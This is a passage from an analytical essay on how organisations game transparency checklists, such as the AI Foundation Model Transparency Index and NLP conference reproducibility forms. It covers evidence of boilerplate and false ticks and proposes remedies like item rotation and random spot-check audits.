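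Companies can also concentrate on the easiest items. Writing a paragraph about bias earns a company the same credit as running a test. In 2024, 12 of the 14 developers described their model's risks and eight demonstrated them with examples. Only five had evaluated the risk of unintentional harm, and only four had evaluated the risk of deliberate misuse. Bommasani and colleagues found the same pattern for safeguards and data labour.

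Companies also respond with boilerplate, reusing the same text whatever the question. In 2025, Anthropic gave the same reply on 27 of the 100 items, saying that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting its competitive position. That reason could apply to almost any item, which makes it hard to dispute. Google declined to disclose information on 30 items but sometimes gave item-specific reasons that a reader could dispute, such as the risk that someone could use details of its data sources to plant corrupted data.

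American listed companies must list their risks in their annual reports. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, counted how often these lists mentioned particular names, places and amounts. Share prices reacted more strongly to the more specific lists, which suggests that investors learned more from them. A checklist item that asks only whether a company describes its risks would give all these lists the same score.

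A score can also draw effort away from things it does not measure. *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, examines how American law schools responded to the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. Schools spent more on scholarships for applicants with high test scores, which raised their rank. Some moved students with lower scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking left out at the time. These changes raised the schools' published averages without improving teaching.

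It is unclear whether AI developers have shifted effort in this way, but they have the opportunity. Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI discloses far more than Anthropic about its models' effects on users' mental health. The index has no item on this topic, so OpenAI could stop these disclosures without losing a point. Stanford HAI also reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was late with the model card for Gemini 2.5, although both companies wrote reports for the index. A company can therefore answer a scorer's questions while neglecting the documents its customers read, though these cases do not show that the index took up staff time that would have gone to those documents.

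### Ticks that the text does not support

Academic conferences provide better evidence on false or careless ticks, because thousands of authors fill in the same form. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 checklists that authors submitted with papers to four natural language processing (NLP) conferences in 2020 and 2021. On each checklist, authors stated, for example, whether their paper linked to its code and whether it gave the number of parameters in each model.

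Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but papers with "yes" on every item were accepted less often than this trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that many of these authors did not answer honestly, since giving the same answer throughout is the quickest way to complete a compulsory form. They did not check the answers against the papers.

Magnusson and colleagues cite a comparison of checklist answers with submitted code from another conference, NeurIPS 2019. Researchers said they had provided code for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer looked. About 29% of these claims therefore had no code to support them at the time. Some of these researchers may have planned to release their code later, as comments in Magnusson and colleagues' own data suggest.

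Magnusson and colleagues recommended publishing the checklists to make authors more accountable. EMNLP, a large NLP conference, did so in 2025, and Jinnath and Zhao analysed all 3,214 in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026). Of the 1,809 checklists in the main track, 281 (15.5%) contained contradictory answers. For instance, an author might say that the study neither used nor created any datasets or software, but then say that the paper documented them.

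Authors who answered "no" to a question that applied to their work had to explain why. Of 2,074 such answers, 213 had no explanation and 721 had an explanation of ten words or fewer. Jinnath and Zhao count both groups, 45% of the total, as failures. Word count is a crude test, since "We used only public data" could be a complete answer to a question about privacy.

Authors who answered "yes" had to cite the section of their paper that supported the answer. When asked whether they had discussed the potential risks of their work, some cited a limitations section that covered only technical shortcomings. Jinnath and Zhao do not say how often this happened, but they flag 132 checklists that cited the same few sections repeatedly. The worst had more than 40 references to fewer than five sections. One section can properly answer several questions, but a reviewer has to read the whole section to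 check.

Publishing the checklists did not end careless answers. It may have made them rarer, but there are no comparable figures for private checklists.

### When scoring has produced useful disclosure

Evidence also suggests that organisations respond to scores in useful ways. Bommasani and colleagues describe a study by Kogen (2022) of Ranking Digital Rights, an index of technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. Kogen read the index's internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly been influential. Interviews are weak evidence of causation, though, because companies rarely explain why they change a policy.

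A study of face recognition came closer to a controlled comparison. In 2017, an audit found that three companies' systems were much less accurate for some groups of people than for others. A year later, Raji and Buolamwini tested systems from the same three companies and two others. The original three had narrowed their gaps considerably, while the other two had gaps about as large as those found in 2017. Five systems is a very small sample, but the auditors measured the systems' performance, so the companies could not have produced this result by rewording a document.

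Bommasani and colleagues made a similar comparison for the Transparency Index. In 2024, the eight developers they had scored before averaged only one point more than the six newcomers, so earlier scoring seems to have mattered little once every developer was writing reports. Its effect may be slightly larger than that gap, because three of the six newcomers released their models' weights, compared with three of the other eight, and developers that release weights tend to score higher.

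The index seems to have led companies to disclose useful facts on some topics. Sixteen companies had promised the US government that they would protect their models' weights from theft. An earlier study found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, eight of 13 companies described their measures. Wan and colleagues attribute the better result to new disclosures that some companies made for the index, although the two studies covered different companies.

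The conference checklists may also have improved reporting. Magnusson and colleagues compared authors' checklist answers with a hand check of 50 papers from 2018, before the checklist existed. For eight of the ten items they could compare, the reporting rate that authors claimed was higher than the rate in the older papers. The real improvement was probably smaller, because authors overstate what they report. Their answers then changed little from one conference to the next, which suggests that any gain came early.

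### Making box-ticking harder

Checklist designers can ask for specific facts. When the index team gave companies more detailed instructions and examples in 2025, answers became longer but addressed the required points more directly. Allison-Hope and Wallace suggest choosing the facts with a test from financial reporting, which treats information as material if leaving it out could change a reader's decision. By that test, an item on whether a company has a risk programme is less useful than one on where its largest risks lie and who is responsible for them.

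The length of an explanation is a poor measure of its factual content. Jinnath and Zhao propose a minimum word count for explanations, but authors could meet it with padding. In the NeurIPS experiment with an AI checklist assistant, longer justifications received better marks even when some of them were invented. A form that rejects contradictory answers would take little effort to build and would have caught all 281 inconsistent checklists.

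Scorers could also limit what companies can prepare for. Companies currently help choose which of their models the index scores, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that a company might pick its best-documented one. The scorers could make the choice themselves or rotate the items. For example, they might publish a pool of 100 items, wait until companies have released their documents, and score a random 25, so that companies would have no reason to favour particular items.

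Rotating which checklist items are scored each year makes scores less precise. If 25 of 100 items were drawn at random, a company that satisfies 40 of the 100 would score 40% on average, with a standard deviation of about 8.5 percentage points. Drawing 50 items would reduce that to about 4.9. Using the same items for every company in a given year would remove some of this variation from comparisons between companies, but comparisons between years would still be affected.

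*U.S. News* later took a more direct approach and began to count part-time students. This closed one loophole, but scorers can only close the loopholes they discover.

Spot checks can catch false claims, which better wording cannot prevent. Suppose three in ten of a company's claims are false, about the rate for claims about code at NeurIPS. An auditor who checked ten claims at random would find at least one false claim 97% of the time. If only one claim in 20 were false, ten checks would find one 40% of the time and 30 checks 79% of the time. The chance of being caught may deter false claims even when the auditor checks only a few.

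Another NLP conference, NAACL, tried a voluntary version in 2022. Authors could submit a link to their code, and the organisers verified it and awarded a badge. About 24% of papers received one, while 46% of submissions had claimed to link to code in the earlier checklists. The figures are not directly comparable because authors could have released code without applying for the badge.

Outsiders can check a link, but they would need the developer's own records to check most claims about safety testing. If a developer reports that outside experts spent 200 hours testing a model, an auditor could ask for the contract and the testers' logs. An index team cannot demand these records, but it could ask each company to let an auditor examine a few randomly chosen claims, and publish the names of the companies that refuse.
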